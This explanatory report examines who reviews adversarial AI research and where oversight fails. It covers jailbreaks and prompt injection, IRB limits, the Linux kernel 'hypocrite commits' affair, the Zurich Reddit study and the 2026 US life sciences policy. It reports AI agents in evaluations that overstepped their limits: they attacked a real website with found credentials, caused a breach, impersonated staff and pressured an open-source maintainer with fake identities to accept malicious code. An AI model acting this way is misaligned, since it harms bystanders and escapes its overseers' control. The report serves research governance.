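# Ethics review of adversarial research on AI systems: who reviews it and where the gaps lie

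## What adversarial AI research is, what harm it can do, and when someone could review it

In adversarial research on AI, researchers try to make an AI system fail or break its rules to learn how attackers might succeed and how to stop them. Most of this research now concerns large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) and agents (programs that use such a model to carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing the web or writing code). University groups, security firms, government institutes and AI companies do this work.

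Adversarial AI research can cause damage without involving research participants, which makes it awkward to oversee. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) usually reviews risky academic research, and other countries have similar boards under other names. Research on human subjects, which roughly means research that gathers data about living people, needs an IRB's approval. A study of how to fool a chatbot normally doesn't gather data about people.

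### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot will normally decline to help with a poison, but a jailbreak can word the request so that it helps. *RICoTA* (2025) recounts that the term used to refer to getting around the restrictions on private systems in general.

In prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements. An applicant who has hidden an instruction in the CV may get the model to follow that instead. This can work because many systems process instructions and data together, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence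 prompt injection* explains. Some writers also include hostile text that a user types straight into the chat. They call this direct prompt injection, and it overlaps with jailbreaking.

Red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Human testers are expensive, so developers increasingly automate the job. In *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers trained an AI agent to attack other models and then used its attacks to train those models to resist.

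That use is the main reason defenders want this research, because a developer can hardly train a model against an attack that nobody on its side has tried. The approach seems to be working. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that training against attacks kept improving during 2025 and that prompt injections succeeded less often over time. It also reported limits to that progress.

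Researchers who argue for openness may still withhold some of their work. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), which the Canadian government helped to fund, calls "rigorous, open study of attack mechanisms" a prerequisite for better defences. The paper leaves out the successful jailbreak prompts, a decision the researchers made themselves.

### Four kinds of harm

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen kinds of people and institutions that a security study can affect. They include study participants, people whose data appear in a dataset, system operators, the general public, the research team and adversaries who might misuse the results. An IRB exists to protect the participants and, often, the people in the dataset, while the other eleven groups are protected by other means or not at all.

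A study can damage live systems while it is still running. In July 2026 the testing firm Irregular reported that a cyber security exercise for OpenAI's models had gone wrong. Its engineers had invented a company for the models to attack inside a simulated network, and the company's name turned out to match a real web domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm normally checks for such clashes but missed this one because the site was little known. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but OpenAI explained that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a handful of runs the models attacked the real site, and CyberScoop reported that they had at one point found and used credentials for it. Earlier that month OpenAI had disclosed a larger incident, covered in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026),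 in which one of its models caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

A study can also produce dangerous text or code as a by-product. In 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, meaning software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Two days later it learned that the program was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University had built it to show what language models could do in an attacker's hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-powered ransomware* reports that they uploaded it during testing to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware, where ESET found it. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes the case as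 a hazard rather than an incident because attackers could adapt the approach but no actual harm had occurred. Jailbreak research produces a more mundane by-product, a collection of answers that the model should not have given.

When an attack is published, other people may use it. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Reuse itself is routine. *AMT-X* (2026), a system for testing chatbots over several turns of conversation, combines jailbreak techniques that others had already published, and does so for defensive purposes. It is harder to establish how readily malicious people could do the same. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to turn the materials of 51 published papers on language processing into proposals for misuse. It did not carry the proposals out, so nobody knows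 whether any would have worked, and it found that language models were unreliable at judging this. Both papers suggest that published work is easy to recombine, but neither examines reuse by actual criminals.

Adversarial research can also harm bystanders and staff. *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who was not a subject of the research. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI,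 reports a similar incident in October, in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed the group's site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data.

The risk to testers is mostly psychological. Their work resembles content moderation, except that they repeatedly prompt the model to produce disturbing material and record how bad it is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) quotes red teamers from Meta who asked an audience at a hacker convention to "be kind to your red teams!" *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects and suggests content warnings, breaks and the right to opt out.

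An ethics committee that first sees the finished paper is too late to prevent most of these harms. Running the experiments can harm a website, a maintainer or a tester, and dangerous code exists from the moment someone writes it. Only harm from the reuse of a published method has to come after publication.

### Advice, conditions and vetoes

Under the World Health Organization's framework for the life sciences, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites, scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and governments share responsibility for controlling biological risks. The same groups are involved in AI research, but they differ greatly in what they can do.

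When guidance is only advisory, the decision stays with the researcher. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, has finalised voluntary guidelines on identifying and mitigating attacks on AI systems, and a laboratory faces no penalty for ignoring them.

Funding conditions apply only to researchers who accept the money. For example, a funder might require a safety plan and stop paying if the researchers abandon it.

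A veto applies even if the researchers disagree, but what it stops depends on who holds it. An IRB can prevent a study that needs its approval from starting. A conference can only keep a paper out of that conference, and rejection does not remove any copy already online.

| Review point | Who holds power | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The researchers and their supervisor; an IRB, if the study has human subjects | Redesign or drop the project; the IRB has a veto |
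| Funding | The funder | Refuse the money or attach conditions to it |
| Experiments | The research team and its institution; the company that supplies the model | Halt the work; restrict or withdraw access |
| Disclosure to the vendor | The researchers, then the vendor | The vendor can fix the flaw and ask for more time |
| Preprint | The researchers; the archive's moderators | The moderators can decline to post the paper |
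| Conference or journal | Reviewers, ethics committee, chairs or editors | Ask for changes, or veto publication in that venue |

### The review points in practice

At the idea stage, nearly everything depends on the researchers. The checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, includes a question about IRB approval. *DACE* (2026), a paper on training models to withstand attacks, answered that the question did not apply because the work used no human subjects or crowdworkers. That was correct, but it meant that the question did not lead to a board reviewing the attacks themselves.

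Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, suggest that researchers with no formal committee should ideally invite someone from outside the project to ask questions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that researchers who work on deceptive AI systems assign each project a risk level before they build anything, and that IRBs, conferences and funders use that level. So far this is only a proposal, and for conference papers the researchers would be rating their own projects.

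A funder sees the plan before anyone has run an experiment, so its objections can still change the work. But it reviews only projects that seek its money. A jailbreak study may need little more than computing time and access to some models, and a team can often get both without a dedicated grant.

Once the experiments begin, the people running them can stop them, and sometimes the company that supplies the model can too. After the Irregular incident, OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions under which a test must stop, CyberScoop reported. A company can't stop experiments on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* used only open-weight models as a precaution against misuse, which is sensible but leaves no supplier in a position to object. When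 the company runs the experiments itself, it may end up examining its own conduct. The review of the Hugging Face breach involved outside advisers, but OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

Approval can also become outdated. AISI had judged that giving agents under test internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The agents' behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. A single review at the start of a project would not have helped much unless someone had reopened it.

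In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the company whose product has a flaw before they tell the public, so that the company has a chance to fix it before attackers exploit it. Cranor and colleagues report that the 2025 rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication appropriate. The notice gives the company information and time, but the company does not usually decide whether there is anything to disclose. The *AMT-X* team concluded that it had nothing to disclose because it had measured a known weakness and had not found a new one. It promised to share details with affected providers on request, but the paper keeps the providers anonymous, so a company would have to guess that it was one of them before asking.

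A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. Cranor and colleagues judge that preprint archives provide less oversight than journals and conferences, and for attack research this is probably the point where oversight is weakest. Authors can publish working code with the paper, and nobody can recall it once others have copied it. Managed access is a middle course, which means releasing sensitive data or code only after checking who wants it and why. At this stage, the authors usually decide whether to use it.

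Conferences and journals are the last who can review the research, and they have the clearest power to refuse it. At some conferences, a peer reviewer can raise an ethics flag on a paper, which sends it to a research ethics committee (REC) for closer examination. Cranor and colleagues prefer a separate committee to leaving ethics with the ordinary reviewers, but they concede that reviewers will miss some papers that should be flagged.

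Such a committee relies partly on the authors' own ethics statement, and some of these statements are easier for an outsider to check than others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, states that its authors tested only publicly documented attacks and kept them in isolated or simulated environments. A reviewer can ask for evidence of these procedures. *AgenticRed* (2026), which automates the design of red-teaming systems, acknowledges that its method might make sophisticated jailbreaking easier and concludes that its contribution "substantially outweighs its risks". That judgment may well be right, but it comes from people who want the paper accepted.

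### An invented study

The following study is hypothetical, but nothing in it is unusual. A team of computer scientists at a university builds a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. The team has no life sciences funding and recruits no participants. It runs the program against several companies' commercial models, using questions about dangerous subjects, including biological weapons, and saves the answers to count how often the jailbreaks worked. Then it posts a preprint with the code and submits the paper to a conference.

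All four kinds of harm are possible. The program sends its attacks to services that other customers are using. The saved answers may contain something dangerous, and graduate students will have to read them. Anyone can download the code on the day the preprint appears, which may be months before the conference decides on the paper. The team also has no biologist, so when a model answers a question about a pathogen, nobody in the laboratory can tell whether the answer is a recipe that would work.

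## The Linux kernel study of 2021 and the limits of human-subjects review

The best-documented dispute over whether an IRB should review attack research concerned the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, rather than AI. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, used the kernel to test how easily someone could slip security flaws into open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. They deceived kernel developers by email, yet the university's IRB, which looked at the study only after a conference had accepted the paper, found that it involved no human subjects. By that standard, a study that only attacks a chatbot is unlikely to fall within an IRB's remit.

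### Five patches under false names

Anyone who wants to change the kernel emails a patch, a short proposed edit, to the developers who maintain that part of the code. They review the patch and accept or reject it. Wu and Lu used the term "hypocrite commits" for patches that appear to fix a small bug while creating a more serious one. In August 2020 they sent some to the kernel's developers from two Gmail accounts under invented names.

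The technical advisory board of the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, later traced the patches. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) lists five. Maintainers judged three faulty and rejected them. They ignored a fourth, a real attempt at a fix sent under the James Bond name by accident, because they already knew the name was false. They accepted the fifth, which the researchers had meant to be faulty but had written correctly by mistake because they misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked.

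No deliberate flaw reached users, but opinions differ on how much credit the maintainers deserve. The advisory board concluded that the review process had worked as intended. The conference's committee examined the same patches and noted that maintainers had rejected the faulty ones for various reasons, not necessarily because they had spotted the planted bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, praises the process in his slides but adds "We got lucky" (Kroah-Hartman (2025), in *Trust and the Linux kernel*).

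The developers lost time. One of them took the sender for a beginner and explained how to correct the patch, but the sender never replied. Mason and colleagues write that reviewers' time is their community's scarcest resource, and that it was especially hurtful for an educational institution to waste a volunteer teacher's effort in this way.

### An ethics review after acceptance

The paper went to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose programme committee later published an account of how it had handled the paper. According to IEEE S&P (2021), four reviewers put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody took it up. Since all the reviewers wanted to accept the paper, the committee did not discuss it at its online meeting.

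The objections began in November 2020, when the researchers posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. Four security professionals and academics wrote to the conference's chairs. Their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* (Linderud and Torres-Arias), complained that the researchers had experimented on open-source developers with no sign of IRB approval. It also warned that tracking down the bad patches might not be enough, because automated systems copy changes from one version of the kernel to others and may miss the later corrections.

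The chairs asked the authors to take the matter to their IRB. The authors filled in a form, the board determined that the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper in the programme. The chairs later called this a mistake, since researchers should get a determination before running an experiment. When the full committee reopened the case in April 2021, it read the IRB documents and found that the board had received too little detail about what the researchers had done, so it is not known what a properly informed board would have decided.

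The two sides also describe the outcome differently. The researchers wrote that they had obtained an "exempt letter". Under US rules, an exempt study has human subjects but falls into a low-risk category to which most of the requirements don't apply. According to the conference, the finding was that the study lay outside the board's jurisdiction, and the university took the same position when it answered the Linux Foundation the following spring.

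### The case for the researchers

Wu and Lu defended the study in December 2020, before the affair became widely known, in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They argue that they studied a process and not the individuals who carry it out, and that they collected no personal information. They write that, as a safety procedure, they would point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, ask the maintainer not to apply it and supply a proper patch. They also say that they kept each patch under five lines to save the reviewers' time, and that the bugs the patches claimed to fix were real.

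They also thought the public had a right to know about the weakness. Lu had helped show in 2013 that malicious apps could get through Apple's review, and according to the FAQ, that work prompted Apple to strengthen its system. Researchers usually justify attack research of any kind this way, and the argument has a good record in computer security.

The advisory board's findings make the safety procedure look weaker. The procedure relied on the researchers to know which of their patches were dangerous, and they were wrong about the one that maintainers accepted into the kernel's code repository. If that patch had contained the flaw they thought it did, the flaw would have stayed in the repository at least until they raised the alarm.

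Consent was a harder problem. *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, Wu and Pakki, 2021) explained that the researchers had not asked for permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout for bad patches. That was true of the people reviewing the patches, but the researchers could still have asked the project's leaders. Similarly, when companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, a senior person authorises the test without the recipients knowing. The conference committee suggested avoiding the problem by running a controlled experiment on a simulated project, which it believed would have produced science at least as good with much less potential for harm.

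An IRB would not necessarily have forbidden the deception either. US rules let a board waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell people afterwards what happened. The committee criticised the Minnesota study for omitting this debriefing, which an IRB could have required with little effect on the research.

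### The ban and the withdrawal

The paper might still have appeared at the conference if the same research group had not submitted some poor patches from an unrelated project to the kernel in April 2021. Kroah-Hartman took them for a continuation of the experiment. "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches," he wrote, in a message reproduced by LWN, a Linux development news site. He then called on maintainers to reject everything from the university until someone had worked out what was happening.

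Leaders of the University of Minnesota's computer science department said they learned the details of the research on 21 April and suspended it the same day, according to the department's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Two days later the Linux Foundation demanded that the university identify all the flawed code, withdraw the paper and ensure that future experiments on people had review and, normally, consent. Its letter stated that kernel developers "are not test subjects", as quoted in TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*.

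Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April, while the conference's chairs were preparing a vote on whether to retract it. In their letter to the chairs (Wu and Lu, 2021), they wrote that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its method. They now accepted that they should have sought the approval of the community's leaders first.

By then the loss of trust had created far more work than the patches themselves. Because the developers no longer knew which of the university's contributions they could trust, they re-examined 435 of them. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing, and other developers had already fixed 25 more. Kroah-Hartman counts 95 people who helped. Most of the faulty contributions seem to have been honest mistakes, but the reviewers could not assume that in advance.

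The kernel project now has a written rule requiring active research on its developers to be opt-in. The conference set up a standing ethics committee for its 2022 edition. The university promised to train its faculty in research ethics. Kroah-Hartman recounts that more incorrect patches arrived the following winter and that the university then admitted it had never held the training. The kernel's maintainers could enforce their demands because they could refuse the university's code.

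Michael Oakes, then the University of Minnesota's incoming interim vice-president for research, did not think that the IRB had failed. He had led IRBs for 20 years. He agreed that the researchers should have asked permission, but he considered it misguided to put computer science experiments through an IRB and thought that the department should oversee them, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). A department has people who understand the code, but this department's leaders did not find out about the study until eight months after the patches went out.

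### What the Common Rule covers

The IRB's finding depended on the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects human subjects in the United States. It applies to research that the participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, point out that universities generally require IRB approval for other human-subjects research too. The Common Rule usually does not cover experiments that an AI company funds itself.

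A board first asks whether a project is research at all. Section 46.102 of the rule, in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". An academic jailbreak study easily meets this definition because its purpose is to inform other people about how models fail. Private testing may fall outside the definition. A company that attacks its own chatbot before launch only to find what needs fixing can argue that it is checking a product rather than seeking general knowledge.

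The next question is whether the research has a human subject, and here the typical jailbreak study drops out. The same section defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with that person, and then uses or analyses it
- obtains, uses, analyses or generates identifiable private information

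Intervention includes manipulating a person's surroundings for the research, and interaction includes ordinary communication. Information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public, as with a medical record. It is also private if it concerns behaviour that they could reasonably expect nobody to be recording. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is.

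In the invented study from the previous section, a university team runs an automatic jailbreak program against commercial models. The researchers communicate with language models, which are not living individuals, and the answers are information about the models. The graduate students who have to read those answers are not subjects, because the study records nothing about them. Customers of the same service are not subjects either, even if the attacks slow it down, and neither is anyone whom a criminal later harms with the published code.

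The definition of a human subject depends on whom the researchers collect information about, so a study can harm a person who isn't its subject. In the Minnesota case, Wu and Lu clearly interacted with living people. The central, unresolved question was whether a maintainer's reply to a bad patch is information about the maintainer or about the kernel's review process. It seems to be both, since the process consists of people making judgements, but the rule has no guidance for such cases.

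The conference committee never agreed on the point, but it did agree that the study had violated the autonomy of what the Menlo Report calls secondary stakeholders, people whom research affects without studying them directly. The Menlo Report, a set of ethical guidelines for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, covers much of what the Common Rule misses, but no IRB has to enforce it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that the department has since archived the report without replacing it.

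Outsiders also disagreed. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader argued that if the study was an experiment on humans, so was any ordinary patch that its author later described in a paper. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the letter to the conference, replied that any harm from an experiment without consent, including wasted time, is unethical, and that the deception made this case worse. Both arguments have some merit. A definition that covered every wasted hour would require boards to review a great deal of harmless work, but deliberate deception is a fairly clear place to draw a line.

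### Why misuse would remain outside

If a board did review a jailbreak study, perhaps because the team had recruited volunteers to measure their reactions to the models' answers, it would apply section 46.111, which lists the conditions for approval. Paragraph (a)(2) requires that the risks to subjects be reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce.

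The same paragraph tells the board not to count the "possible long-range effects" of putting a study's findings to use among the risks it is responsible for judging. The rule's example is the possible effect of research on public policy. Misuse of a published jailbreak also fits, because someone else applies what the researchers learned. The board could require the team to warn volunteers about disturbing material, but it would have no basis in this paragraph for objecting when the team put its attack code online.

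The paragraph starts from risks to subjects, and the victims of a criminal who downloads the code would not be subjects, however soon the harm came. It would therefore not help much to argue that harm on the day the code appears is not "long-range", though that is a fair reading of the words.

A review board may count the importance of what a study will teach as a reason to approve it, but may not count the damage that other people could do with the same knowledge. For most research this restriction is sensible. Without it, a board could block work on drugs, policing or immigration whenever its members disliked the likely conclusions, and few boards have the expertise to predict how a security technique will spread. But the restriction means that somebody else has to consider misuse. Stanford's funding panel and Germany's committees for security-relevant research are two attempts to assign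 that job.

### "Not applicable"

Attack papers usually address human-subjects review in a line or two. The IRB question on the NeurIPS checklist also asks whether the researchers described the risks to study participants and told participants about them. A paper on a study without participants can answer that the question does not apply, as *DACE* does.

In automated red teaming, that answer is normally correct. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for comparing such methods, in which one language model writes the attacks, another responds and automated judges score the result. The people closest to being participants are those who wrote online film reviews. For one task, the researchers took the first four words of reviews from a public collection of 50,000 and had the attacking model add to them. The reviewers had published those words, so they were hardly private,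 and the study drew no conclusions about the reviewers.

Authors and reviewers err when they treat "not applicable" as proof that a study is ethical. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. In the papers that discussed ethics, authors focused on board approval, the protection of human subjects and the disclosure of flaws to vendors, and seldom weighed a study's harms against its benefits. They thus tended to report on matters that had an established procedure. Submitting a study without human subjects to an IRB may not help, because the board can decline to review it and often lacks the technical knowledge to judge it.

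In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, encourages researchers to consult an IRB if their work could have negative outcomes. As quoted by Cranor and colleagues, it also warns that IRBs are not expected to understand security research well and that approval "does not absolve researchers from considering ethical aspects of their work". In response to the Minnesota case, IEEE S&P decided that its new ethics committee would examine papers with ethical problems even if an IRB had approved the research.

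### When AI attack research does have human subjects

Paying people to attack a model does not by itself make them human subjects. If a university hires 50 testers and records only which of their attempts succeeded, it can argue that the data describe the model rather than the testers. If the researchers also compare testers by age or profession, analyse how individuals approach the task, or survey them about distress, they are gathering information about living people through interaction and need to submit the study to the IRB. The board could then require content warnings and a right to opt out.

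It can also be unclear whether human raters are research subjects. Many studies employ people to decide whether a model's answer is harmful, often because automated judges make mistakes. A rater who applies a fixed set of criteria works much like a measuring instrument, whereas a study of whether women and men judge the same answer differently is about the raters themselves. Many projects fall between the two, and after their experience with the IRB, Wu and Lu advised researchers not to settle such questions for themselves.

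The 2023 NeurIPS code of ethics, also quoted by Cranor and colleagues, has a broader test than the federal one. It applies whenever researchers, or "a technical system", interact directly with human participants, and it makes little difference whether the data are about the participant or the machine. When it applies, authors must follow their institution's procedures, and if there are none they can arrange an informal equivalent, such as a review by colleagues.

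The Common Rule can apply to research on real users' conversations even if the researchers never contact anyone. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness can reasonably expect the exchange to stay private. If a team tests its attacks on logs of such conversations and can readily tell who wrote them, it is using identifiable private information. Logs with the identities removed don't meet that definition, but removing them is difficult because people type in their own names, employers and family troubles. Logs that users have knowingly made public are no longer private.

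Tests on live systems are harder to classify. Suppose researchers plant a harmless prompt injection on a public website to see whether visitors' AI assistants obey it. They have altered the visitors' environment for research, much as Wu and Lu did with the maintainers' inboxes. But if they record only how the assistants behaved, they can say, as Wu and Lu did, that they were studying a system and not its users. An IRB could reasonably decide either way, so researchers have good reason to ask it before the experiment starts.

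### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

One prominent AI study clearly involved human subjects. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive language models were by using them to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers did not tell users that the comments came from an AI, and some comments included invented personal histories, such as that of a rape survivor. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, gender and political views of the user being replied to from that user's earlier posts.

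This study of persuasion was not adversarial research in the sense of trying to make an AI system fail, but it is a useful comparison because an ethics committee saw the plan before the experiment began. The university later explained that the committee, part of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, had considered the project exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

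The university said that the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. Swiss law requires an ethics committee's authorisation for research on diseases and the human body, but that requirement does not cover a study of online arguments. The researchers went ahead without telling participants in advance, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-written comments. According to the forum's moderators, they also moved from general arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

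The researchers' defence resembled the one from Minnesota. They said that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, that a team member had checked each comment before it was posted, and that society needed to know how well AI could persuade. These are serious reasons, and the last has become stronger as models have improved. But they do not explain the false claims of trauma, which the researchers could have left out while still keeping users unaware of the experiment.

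A US university could hardly have found that the same proposal involved no human subjects, since the researchers intervened in people's conversations and analysed their replies. Its IRB could have stopped the study, but it could also have waived consent and let it go ahead. The forum's moderators told its members about the Zurich experiment in April 2025, and after the outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. The faculty's committee announced that it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The Linux kernel's developers had already demanded similar coordination from anyone who wanted to experiment on them.

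## The US high-risk life sciences policy of 2026 and its treatment of computational research

An IRB must not consider what other people might do with a study's findings, but the US government has long wanted someone to do so in the life sciences. Since July 2026, a single policy has barred federal money for the most dangerous experiments and required outside review of those that are nearly as dangerous. The policy mainly covers work with viruses, bacteria, toxins and similar agents. It does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer (in silico research), even if the researchers design a new pathogen, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

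### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 policy

After the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, identified seven research activities that could make biological weapons easier to develop. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University described this history at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

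In 2012 the US government adopted a policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. The definition covers only the life sciences, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The 2012 policy dealt with oversight by federal agencies, and a second policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions responsible for part of that oversight.

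Scientists had identified mutations that could let a dangerous bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. This kind of work became known as gain-of-function research, and it started a long argument about whether anyone should do it or publish it. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some of this research. The pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on how departments should review research on potential pandemic pathogens.

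According to the CITI Program, a provider of research ethics training, a policy issued in May 2024 combined these strands of oversight and raised the number of listed agents and toxins from 15 to 91. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) also included a section on in silico models and computational approaches, but the section's heading described the guidance as voluntary.

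The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the government to revise or replace the policy and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. According to the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, told grant holders it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight and suspend the rest. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July. It supersedes the 2024 policy and the oversight arrangements of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

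### Seven outcomes

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project has to meet two conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. First, it must involve a biological agent and seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" (hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules)
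- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it to evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating an eradicated or extinct agent again

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for example to public health, farming, the economy or national security. Relevant experts must consider the chance of a bad outcome more than trivial, so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Federal agencies may not fund a project that meets both conditions. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could meet both, but only after a review establishes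 that the project will not.

The outcomes resemble the activities that worried the National Academies committee in 2004. The bigger change, which Cobb (2026) describes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, is the move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. In principle, this suits AI-designed organisms well, since a new agent could not already have been listed.

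The policy also leaves more to judgement. ASPR calls it "a single, clear standard" in its summary of the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But some scientists, including some who want tighter regulation, fear that the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will support, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

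### Attestation, review and audit

Before applying for federal money, a project's lead researcher must determine whether the work is or might become dangerous gain-of-function research, and must attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate.

If the answer is "possibly", the researcher and an institutional review entity write an initial analysis of the project's risks and benefits. The entity is a committee of at least five people who know enough about the life sciences to judge such research and have no conflict of interest. If an agency is seriously considering the proposal, the researcher and the committee also write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the project from becoming the prohibited kind.

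The agency passes these documents to the single independent third-party review body that is to serve the whole government. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in an expedited review for a declared emergency or a critical national security need. The funding agency then decides. The body's independence is somewhat limited because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it, although members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

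After funding begins, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly looks like dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. These requirements address a weakness of one-off approval, which can become outdated as the work changes. The AI Security Institute discovered this weakness when its agents became too capable for an earlier judgement about internet access to remain valid.

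Most researchers will presumably attest that their work raises no such concern, so no committee has to look further. The U.S. Government policy allows the review body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, so even a 2% audit would comply. Agencies are also supposed to look for misclassified proposals, but they too depend heavily on what the researcher has written.

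An institution or researcher who violates the policy can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Award terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly.

These requirements depend on federal funding. A university that receives federal life sciences money must also look for risky projects funded by others and report them annually, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would need further legislation.

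### The deadlines

The policy set several dates, counted from 20 July 2026.

| Deadline | What was due | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days: 18 October 2026 | The independent review body | None found |
| 120 days: 17 November 2026 | A list of entities of concern; agencies' guidance to institutions | None found |
| 180 days: 16 January 2027 | Institutional committees, training and new award terms | Not yet due |

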